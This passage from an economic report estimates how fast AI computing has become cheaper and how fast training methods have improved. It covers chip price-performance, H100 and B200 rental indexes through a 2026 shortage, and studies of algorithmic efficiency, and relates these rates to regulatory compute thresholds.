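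Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022. Converted in the same way, their average cost of computation on general-purpose processors fell by 36 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 percent from 2005 to 2015 and only 3 percent from 2015 to 2022. After 2005, the cost fell faster on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, by 28 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17 percent from 2015 to 2022.

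The averages combine tests that give very different results. From 2015 to 2022, costs fell by 11 percent a year when measured by how many integer tasks a processor completes in a given time, but rose by 15 percent a year when measured by how fast it completes a single floating-point task.

Coyle and Hampton also had no data on how much computing people do on each type of chip, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs made up 5 percent of the total by 2022, the combined index fell by 4 percent a year after 2015. With a GPU share of 45 percent, which is based on a list of the top 500 supercomputers, it fell by 13 percent a year, and with a share of 50 percent it fell by 17 percent a year. That last rate is slightly faster than the decline for GPUs alone because the index averages price levels with shifting weights. A move toward the cheaper chip therefore counts as a price cut, even if neither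 chip's price changes. A chained index avoids this by averaging price changes.

### Cloud prices

*The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) measures the price of rented computing with hedonic regressions on 4,079 posted prices for Amazon's virtual machines, controlling for processor power, memory, storage, operating system and region. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 7 percent a year from 2009 to 2016, with declines of about 5 percent a year through the end of 2013 and 10.5 percent a year after that. Database prices fell by more than 11 percent a year from 2010 to 2016, and storage prices fell by about 17 percent a year from 2009 to 2016.

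In most quarters the price of a virtual machine did not change. The largest drop, 28 percent, came in early 2014, when Amazon replaced most of its machine types with much better ones at similar posted prices. Microsoft had just begun to post its prices, and the study suggests that Amazon was partly responding to competition. A rental index therefore reflects providers' profit margins as well as technology, and a few years of data can give a misleading trend.

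The British figures show a steeper decline. Coyle reports that Amazon's posted UK prices fell by 72 percent over 35 quarters and quality-adjusted prices by 83 percent, or about 14 and 18 percent a year. The adjustment used the number of floating-point operations per second for each processor core, according to *Measurement issues in the digital economy*, a summary from ESCoE, the research centre behind this work. The British and American studies cover different countries and periods and use different methods, so they don't establish a single rate. Both show a decline, which Coyle and Nguyen (2020) say the official statistics of the time missed, in *Cloud Computing, Cross-Border Data Flows and New Challenges for Measurement in Economics*.

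The American study covers only on-demand prices, which customers pay without any commitment. It leaves out reserved capacity, the spot market and volume discounts. A customer who switches from on-demand rental to these cheaper options sees their prices fall faster than the study shows for a while. Because AI developers reserve their chips in advance, posted on-demand prices are a poor guide to what they pay.

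### Which measure of quality an AI index should use

An index for AI training could define quality by a chip's peak speed, by its memory and networking, or by the speed it achieves in a real training run. Peak speed is the easiest to find, since manufacturers publish it. But chips in a training run also have to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with thousands of other chips, and extra peak speed is wasted if these steps are too slow. Suppose a new chip rents for the same price as an old one and has twice the peak speed, but utilization drops from 50 to 35 percent. The price per operation falls by 50 percent at peak speed, but by only 29 percent at the speed the developer achieves. An index based on peak speed would therefore overstate progress in this case, even though technical characteristics understated it for Intel's processors.

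A hedonic regression could put a separate value on memory and networking, but it needs many different products, and only a few AI chips are on sale at any time. A better option is to time the same training job on every chip, with the model, data and method fixed. If engineers could improve the method, the index would include gains in algorithmic efficiency, and multiplying it by A(t) would count those gains twice.

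Test jobs also go out of date, and SPEC revised its tests every two or three years. Nordhaus thought that builders of supercomputers had probably tuned their machines to the test used to rank them. Data can also become unavailable, as when Amazon stopped publishing the processor rating that the American cloud study relied on.

### Arithmetic with fewer bits

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns, 8 bits allow 256 and 4 bits only 16, so shorter formats round numbers more coarsely. But a chip designed for short formats can do more operations per second, because its circuits are smaller and it has less data to move.

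Suppose the chip from the earlier worked example performs its 10^18 operations per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, and runs twice as fast in 8-bit and four times as fast in 4-bit. Suppose also that, because of rounding errors, a developer needs 10 percent more operations in 8-bit and 60 percent more in 4-bit to get an equally good model. These penalties are invented, and real ones depend on the model and on which steps the developer runs in the shorter format.

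| Format | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations for an equally good model | Cost of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| 8-bit | $50 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | $55 million |
| 4-bit | $25 million | 1.6 × 10^26 | $40 million |

From the first row to the last, the measured price per FLOP falls by 75 percent and the cost of an equally good model falls by 60 percent, although the chip and its rent stay the same. Under California's definition, a 4-bit operation counts toward 10^26 just as much as a 16-bit one. The cost of 10^26 operations in whatever format developers use is therefore the right price for predicting who can afford to cross a compute threshold, but the cost of an equally good model is the right one for predicting what a given budget can train.

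Earlier researchers adjusted for the length of numbers, but their methods don't work well for shorter formats. Nordhaus kept length constant when comparing addition times, and one of his performance measures standardised on 32 bits. An index that counted a 16-bit operation as half of a 32-bit one, an 8-bit operation as a quarter, and so on would be too strict, because it would show no gain from shorter formats for the chip in the example. Nordhaus also used a 1966 formula that multiplies performance by the number of bits minus seven, which would give a 4-bit chip a negative score. Coyle and Hampton measured GPUs only in 32-bit arithmetic, reasoning that price trends are similar across formats. That is reasonable for comparing chips within one format, but it leaves out what developers save by switching to a shorter one.

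Shorter number formats can also distort forecasts. If formats shrank from 16 bits to 4 over five years, and each halving doubled speed, measured price-performance would rise by a factor of about 1.32 a year, nearly all of the 1.35 assumed in the earlier example. The trend could not last, because a 4-bit format can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit.

### Chips, rented hours or whole training runs

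Chip prices follow the technology most closely, but they leave out servers, networking, electricity and buildings. To turn a purchase price into a cost per operation, the statistician has to assume how long the chip lasts and how heavily the owner uses it. Nordhaus assumed 2,000 hours a year, which suits an office computer. An AI data centre that runs its chips for 8,000 hours a year spreads the purchase price over four times as many operations. The assumed hours affect the level of the index, but they affect its trend only if usage rises or falls over time.

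Rental prices already include most of these costs. They also best match the cost test in California's failed SB 1047, which used average cloud prices. Their weaknesses, as seen in the cloud studies, are undisclosed discounts and swings in providers' margins.

The cost of a whole training run is closest to what a cost threshold measures. But there are few runs, no two are alike, and developers rarely publish what they cost. For tracking price trends, the hourly rental price of hardware, adjusted for the speed it achieves, seems the most practical measure, using reserved prices wherever developers or providers disclose them.

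The index should also stay in current dollars, because a $100 million threshold in a statute does not rise with prices. Nordhaus removes general inflation, as do Coyle and Hampton, which suits the study of productivity. If inflation runs at 2.5 percent, a price that falls 17 percent a year in real terms falls about 15 percent a year in current dollars.

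## How fast AI chips and rented computing have become cheaper

Developers buy some of their chips and rent the rest. From 2023 to 2025, a dollar spent on new AI chips bought roughly 50% more computing each year. The hourly rent for a given chip fell until late 2025, then rose sharply when supply ran short.

### Chips bought outright

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each chip's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a gain of about 33 percent a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time was 2.24 to 2.72 years.

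Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that the rate of improvement in speed per dollar depended on which GPUs they included. Among 26 GPUs common in machine-learning research, speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, with an uncertainty interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Among the 57 GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in a given month, doubling took 2.95 years. They suspected that the research GPUs seemed to improve faster partly because laboratories had switched to better GPUs over time. They settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below 2 or above 3 implausible.

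Epoch AI's newest estimate, which is outside that range, is that speed per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year. These figures are in constant 2025 dollars, and in current dollars the rate is 45 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, still gives the 49 percent figure.

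The new estimate covers 24 AI chips and weights them by how much buyers spent on each one every quarter. It multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This makes it a better guide to what AI companies buy than the 2022 study, but it covers only twelve quarters. Speed per dollar grew by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. The fitted trend is also steeper than the 40 percent annual growth between the first and last quarters, from about 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Because the sample includes only one big generational change, the true uncertainty is probably wider than the stated interval.

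Very little of the gain came from price cuts on existing chips. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7 percent a year. A matched-model index, which tracks the prices of the same products over time, would have missed most of the progress, much as it did for Intel's processors.

### What each chip generation added

The table compares four Nvidia chips. The H100 price and the last column come from Epoch AI, and the speeds come from Nvidia's specifications. The other prices are calculated from those numbers, in late-2025 dollars.

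| Chip | Price | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Peak speed adjusted for bits (H100 = 1) | Adjusted speed per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About $13,000 | 312 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| H100 | $26,000 | 989 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 | About $37,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | About $42,000 | 2,500 | 3.8 | 2.33 |

Each generation of AI chips costs more than the last, but speed has risen faster than price. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, and has roughly 200 times the performance.

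The GB300 is faster than the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic but equally fast in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. A developer training in those two formats therefore gets only about 1.55 times the H100's speed per dollar from a GB300, less than from a GB200. Removing the 4-bit gain from Epoch AI's data lowers the growth between the first and last quarters from 40 percent a year to about 31 percent. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of Nvidia's chips, because it mixes formats from 16 bits down to 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. In a fixed format, the study finds that peak speed doubled every 1.44 to 1.69 years, while memory improved more slowly, which limits the gain in real training runs.

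Some developers also pay much less per operation than others. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the speed per dollar of Nvidia's H100. The TPU price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100 price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google's own researchers may get something like that advantage, but a company renting the chip from Google also pays Google's margin.

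### Power, networks and buildings

To train a model, a developer needs complete servers, which cost more than the chips alone. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a server price index in 2026 lists an asking price of $179,000 for a bare board with eight H100s, or about $22,400 per chip. The median asking price for a complete new eight-chip server was $324,438, or $40,555 per chip. The buyer also needs networking between servers, a building, cooling and electricity. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a widely used chart of chip progress, and Epoch AI's estimates both leave out these running costs.

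The cost of buildings, cooling and electricity depends mostly on how much power the chips draw. If the cost of building and supplying a megawatt of capacity stays the same, this cost per operation falls only as fast as chips become more energy-efficient. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite a 2019 study of more than 4,000 GPUs in which speed per watt doubled every three to four years, about half as fast as speed per dollar has recently grown.

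Suppose chips make up half the cost of an operation at first, and their speed per dollar rises 49 percent a year, Epoch AI's rate. The remaining costs halve every 3.5 years. After 3.5 years, the chip cost has fallen to a quarter of its original level and the other costs to half of theirs. The total is 37 percent of what it was, equivalent to an improvement of about 32 percent a year instead of 49. The costs that fall more slowly now make up two-thirds of the total, so the total falls more slowly from then on.

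Some of these other costs have risen. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in the first quarter of 2026 contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of components, and some data-centre operators delayed or cancelled purchases.

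### The rent of an H100 since 2023

The H100 has the longest useful record of rental prices of any chip used in large-scale AI training. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes two price series for it, a composite and a one-year series. The composite combines prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces with survey data on contracts. The one-year series gives the range covering the middle half of the prices that buyers and sellers report for a one-year commitment, usually with about 25 percent paid in advance. The last column below shows the cost of 10^26 operations at the midpoint of that range, assuming 50 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

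| Period | Composite, per hour | One-year contract, per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | No figure | $2.70–3.40 | $171 million |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | $167 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 | $132 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | $112 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 | $110 million |
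| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $95 million |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | $100 million |
| April 2026 | No figure | $2.10–2.70 | $135 million |

The midpoint of the one-year price fell from $3.05 to $1.70 by October 2025, or about 21 percent a year. By April 2026 it had risen back to $2.40, close to its level two years earlier. Over the full three years, it fell only about 8 percent a year.

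Many observers had expected prices to fall, because Blackwell chips were arriving in large numbers and could do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to a surge in demand for running models, especially AI agents and image and video generators, and to the disruption to server purchases. By March 2026 it was almost impossible to find an H100 to rent for any length of contract, and some customers renewed two- or three-year-old contracts at the original price.

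Rents stayed above their 2025 low for the rest of the year. According to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*, Carmen Li, head of the price-data company Silicon Data, said shortly before the planned October launch of futures contracts on GPU rents that H100 and A100 rents had risen about 20 percent since January and had recently been flat. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an H100 price of $2.74 an hour for actual rentals from smaller cloud companies and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates.

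### Newer chips in 2026

The rental price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose much faster. Tunguz reports that it went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later on an index from the price-data company Ornn. The same index rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, according to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. SemiAnalysis' B200 figure rose less over those three months, from $5.52 to $6.62.

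Tunguz links the jumps to releases of major AI models, each of which came before or during a rise in the B200's price. That may be partly right, but companies now release models so often that almost any price rise will happen close to a release.

Advertised rental prices for newer chips have also risen. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups chips by age and takes the median on-demand rate for each group. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the group that includes the H100 and A100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 and the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the newest group's increase may come from a changing mix of products, since the group combines the B200 and B300 with a consumer graphics card that rents for far less.

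The SemiAnalysis composite put the rent for an H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, and a B200 rented for the same price in December 2026. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so the number of operations a dollar bought rose by roughly 30 percent a year over a little more than three years. Supply was tight on both dates, which makes this a fairer comparison than one between a shortage and a glut.

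But at $6.62, a B200 costs about $2.90 for each H100's worth of 16-bit speed, slightly more than the $2.74 customers paid for an H100 in October. B200 customers were presumably paying for its larger memory and fast 4-bit arithmetic, which are especially useful for running large models. A developer who only wanted cheap 16-bit operations would have had little reason to switch.

By late November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 an hour to about $11 after Anthropic returned some chips. Brokers told The Information that some startups may have committed to more servers than they could use (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They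 Don’t Need*).

The indexes did not yet show a general fall. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85 on November 28, and showed that the H100 had risen over the week. SpaceX's new price was close to these market prices. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that on-demand prices had dipped once, when new US rules cut off Chinese users' remote access to advanced chips. The evidence as of early December suggests the market was more likely near its peak than in decline, but the reports of unsold servers are recent, and some prices respond slowly.

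The price of using AI models fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose, so lower usage prices do not show that training became cheaper. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the rental indexes sample

An H100 can have several rental prices on the same day because price indexes cover different parts of the market. The indexes differ mainly in whether they track advertised prices, completed rentals or negotiated contracts.

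Advertised prices are the easiest to collect. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft set of rules from July, describes an index that averages on-demand prices from marketplaces and from 15 "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It excludes the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers. Every listing counts equally, but no provider can make up more than 25 percent of the index. SemiAnalysis' composite includes hyperscalers and gives them extra weight.

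Ornn uses only spot prices from completed transactions, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. Customers actually paid these prices, but they cover only computing rented at short notice. Silicon Data (2025) built its H100 index from 3.5 million prices on various rental platforms, adjusted for differences in configuration. CME Group, which runs commodity exchanges, chose Silicon Data's indexes for its planned futures. CME and several trading firms also own shares in Silicon Data, so a regulator who wanted to use the index in a rule would have to consider whether it is independent.

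SemiAnalysis tracks one-year contract prices by surveying more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies each month and checking their answers against transactions, including some it arranges itself. It argues that contracts of six months or longer make up most of the market, and that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. The early 2026 shortage supports this. From October 2025 to March 2026, the midpoint of the one-year price rose by 38 percent, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so hardly anyone could rent at the posted prices.

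Safeguards against bad data can add to the delay. CF Benchmarks would drop a provider whose average price changes by more than 33 percent from one reading to the next, until that price comes within 30 percent of the median for the other providers. This catches typing errors. But on-demand providers tend to hold a price steady for months and then change it in one step, so the rule could also drop the first provider to respond to a real shortage.

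### How rent depends on the length of the contract

Customers who commit for longer normally pay less per hour. In the second half of 2023, the one-year H100 price was less than half the composite price. Developers of the largest models tend to sign four- or five-year contracts for entire data centres.

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by annual revenue per megawatt of capacity because many of the largest deals do not state a price per chip.

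| Commitment | Annual price per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| Ninety days' notice after an initial period | $22–50 million (HSBC estimate) |
| Three years | Over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million |

Building a megawatt of capacity costs $8.6–11.4 million a year, spread over five years. The cheapest five-year contract in the comparison is priced close to that cost, while the shortest contracts bring in about four times that cost. Part of the gap may also reflect when the parties signed, because a contract from before the shortage would be cheaper whatever its length.

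Silicon Data found that long-term contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some customers were desperate to secure future capacity (SiliconANGLE, April 2026). MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* discusses the opposite pattern, which traders call backwardation, in which capacity available today costs more than capacity for later delivery because it is scarce now and buyers expect it to get cheaper. Either pattern can occur in a shortage, depending on how long customers expect the shortage to last.

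### Why rents can rise while computing gets cheaper to produce

The price of a rented operation can be written as

p(t) = c(t) × m(t)

where c(t) is the cost of producing the operation on new equipment and m(t) is the ratio of the rent to that cost. Better chips lower c(t) fairly steadily over several years. The ratio m(t) depends on how much computing customers want compared with how much is already installed, and supply takes time to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre of a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Until new capacity opens, the available chips go to the customers who will pay most.

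If c(t) falls by 25 percent in a year while m(t) rises from 1.1 to 2, the rent per operation rises by 36 percent. When the shortage ends and m(t) returns to 1.1, the rent falls much faster than production costs do. Some of the decline in H100 rents between 2023 and 2025 probably came from a falling m(t), because the series begins during an earlier shortage.

A smooth trend fitted to rents mixes the two terms. In October 2025, an analyst extending the 21 percent annual decline in the one-year H100 price would have forecast about $1.51 for April 2026. The actual midpoint was 59 percent higher. If price-performance normally improves by 35 percent a year, that six-month forecast was off by a year and a half of progress. An analyst using the full three-year record would have expected declines of only 8 percent a year, and would have counted the effect of the shortage as part of the long-run trend.

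Errors of this kind tend to matter less in longer forecasts. Even a doubling of m(t) is small compared with the change in c(t) over ten years, but such a doubling can outweigh all the progress in hardware over one or two years.

### Low, central and high rates

Later calculations need the annual improvement in operations per dollar, in current dollars and for the whole cost of computing. The evidence supports these three rates:

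| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual improvement factor | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Annual fall in price per operation | 9% | 26% | 33% |
| Doubling time of operations per dollar | 7.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Cost after five years of a run that costs $100 million today | $62 million | $22 million | $13 million |

The central rate is close to several estimates based on different data. Operations per dollar improved by a factor of 1.33 a year in Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's long series, about 1.31 in Epoch AI's data on recent purchases (excluding the GB300's 4-bit gain), and about 1.30 in the comparison of H100 and B200 rental prices. A rough check on actual training runs gives a higher figure. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year, so operations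 per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.43 a year.

The low rate roughly matches the change in the price of a one-year H100 contract from early 2023 to April 2026. It would fit a developer who keeps using older chips or paying scarcity prices, but neither seems likely to last a decade. The high rate is close to Epoch AI's headline figure and assumes that developers benefit fully from shorter number formats and that power, networking and buildings get cheaper as fast as chips do. The top of Epoch AI's interval, 66 percent a year, seems too high for a long forecast because number formats can't keep getting shorter.

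A forecast for a single year also needs a margin for shortages and gluts. A factor of 1.6 above or below the trend would cover the error in the H100 example. The B200's spot price moved by much more than that in 2026, but developers of the largest models mostly buy their chips or rent them on long contracts, where prices change less abruptly.

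## How fast better training methods cut the computing needed

Algorithmic efficiency, A(t) in the earlier formulas, is harder to measure than the price of computing because it has no market price. Researchers instead find models that perform equally well and compare how much computing each took to train. Their estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6-fold to almost 60-fold. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the studies hold fixed.

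### Image classifiers

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. Their AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of ImageNet pictures. By 2019, the most efficient classifier needed 44 times fewer operations to reach that level, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half as many operations per pass. The computing needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

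Even this fairly direct measurement depends on small choices. AlexNet got within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and found that the computing needed halved every 9 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

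### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The most cited estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's error in predicting text, L, to its number of parameters, P, and its number of training tokens, D:

L = a / P^α + b / D^β

The constants a, b, α and β come from the data. In the formula, progress makes each parameter and token count for more over time, so P becomes P × e^(gt) and D becomes D × e^(ht), where t is the year. Training compute is proportional to P × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the computing needed for a given error halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

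They fitted about 90 versions of this equation to 231 models, tested on Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and most people round it to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, two- to sixfold, and attributes it to a 2024 study.

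The main difficulty is that developers adopted better methods and larger computers at the same time, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. The equation also assumes that all developers are equally good at any date. Anson Ho, who worked on the study, has since written in an Epoch AI newsletter that this assumption could inflate the estimate by up to a factor of nine. With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

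### Many benchmarks on one scale

Error in predicting text says little about whether a model can write software or solve a chemistry problem. Benchmarks test such skills, but most last only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale:

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

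Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models puts all the models on one capability scale, even those that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The next step relates capability to training compute, C:

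capability = k × ln C + q

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and q measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires a family of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year, which had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

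However, the estimated annual gain varies widely with the model family used to calculate k. It is fivefold with Llama, fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to 50-fold. The whole result depends on k, which is estimated from only four models in each family. The central estimate rises to ninefold if we track the models with the highest q at each date instead of the most capable ones.

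*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 models on a single benchmark, the exam-style MMLU-Pro. Its regression separates progress that all developers shared from each developer's own advantage. Shared progress cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the study's first period, centred on spring 2023, and its last, centred on late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

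### Experiments with old and new methods

Researchers can also train models with old and new methods and compare them directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Most of the improvements they tested each cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

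The largest change was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 7.9-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical large run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives gains of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so this result extends the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude.

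Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the measured gains, because few recent changes to the models had a large effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining a public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. Newer data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, the lowest of the estimates for language models. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold, and the study left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

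### The case for sixtyfold

Aaron Scher's analysis for MIRI, the source of the 16-fold and 60-fold figures mentioned earlier, uses a simpler method. Scher picks a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. Scher repeats this for a series of scores. The weighted average of the slopes is a 57-fold fall a year, and the median is 16-fold.

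The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Seven and a half months after that model came out, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model from its next generation, which did better on the benchmarks and took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. This elevenfold reduction in training compute is equivalent to about 47-fold a year.

A critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The critic argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent model that later matched them would appear to show a large gain in efficiency. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic conceded the point.

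The critic's other objection is stronger. The slopes for individual scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and each line is based on at most eight record-setting models. Without the 30,000-fold line, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. Scher's own best guess is about 20-fold rather than 57-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. The critic agreed that threefold is too low an estimate of how fast later developers catch up.

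### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Models | Performance held fixed | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | Error in predicting text | 2.1 | Not given |
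| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | Ten fairly easy benchmarks | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro score | About 3.5 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 179 language models | Combined scale of 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Record-setting models, 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 16–57 | 2–200 |

Studies that measure error in predicting text find slower progress than most studies that use benchmarks. Developers can choose training data that resembles a benchmark, so a model improves more on the benchmark than on text in general. Some of that gain is real and some is just preparation for the test. The effect varies by subject. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a mathematics benchmark, their estimate of shared progress over the same period rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold.

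The studies also differ in whose progress they follow. Some measure how much more a leading developer gets from the same computing each year, and others measure how quickly other developers match what the leader has already done. Catching up is easier because followers know the result is possible and can often copy the methods or train on the leader's outputs. The first model to reach a level of performance may also have used far more computing than it needed. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. That difference can't be treated as a monthly rate of technical progress, because a fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold a year.

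The estimated gain also depends on which developers are counted as followers. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could reach a modest MMLU-Pro score, first reached in January 2023. By the end of their data in March 2025, the computing needed had fallen 50-fold among major developers, or at least sixfold a year. When they included small developers, it had fallen almost 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year.

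Distillation accounts for some of this reduction. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its parent model's performance and took 3 percent as much computing to train. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate because the small model's total leaves out the computing used to train its parent. Scher included them because developers will go on using existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice is the right one for the European threshold, because the Commission doesn't count the parent's training either.

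Post-training raises a similar problem. The 2024 estimate leaves it out, and the later ones count some of its benefits but little of the computing it uses, which developers seldom disclose. Epoch AI reports that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Any study that compares these models with older ones counts that whole gain as training efficiency, although part of it comes from the extra computing they use to answer.

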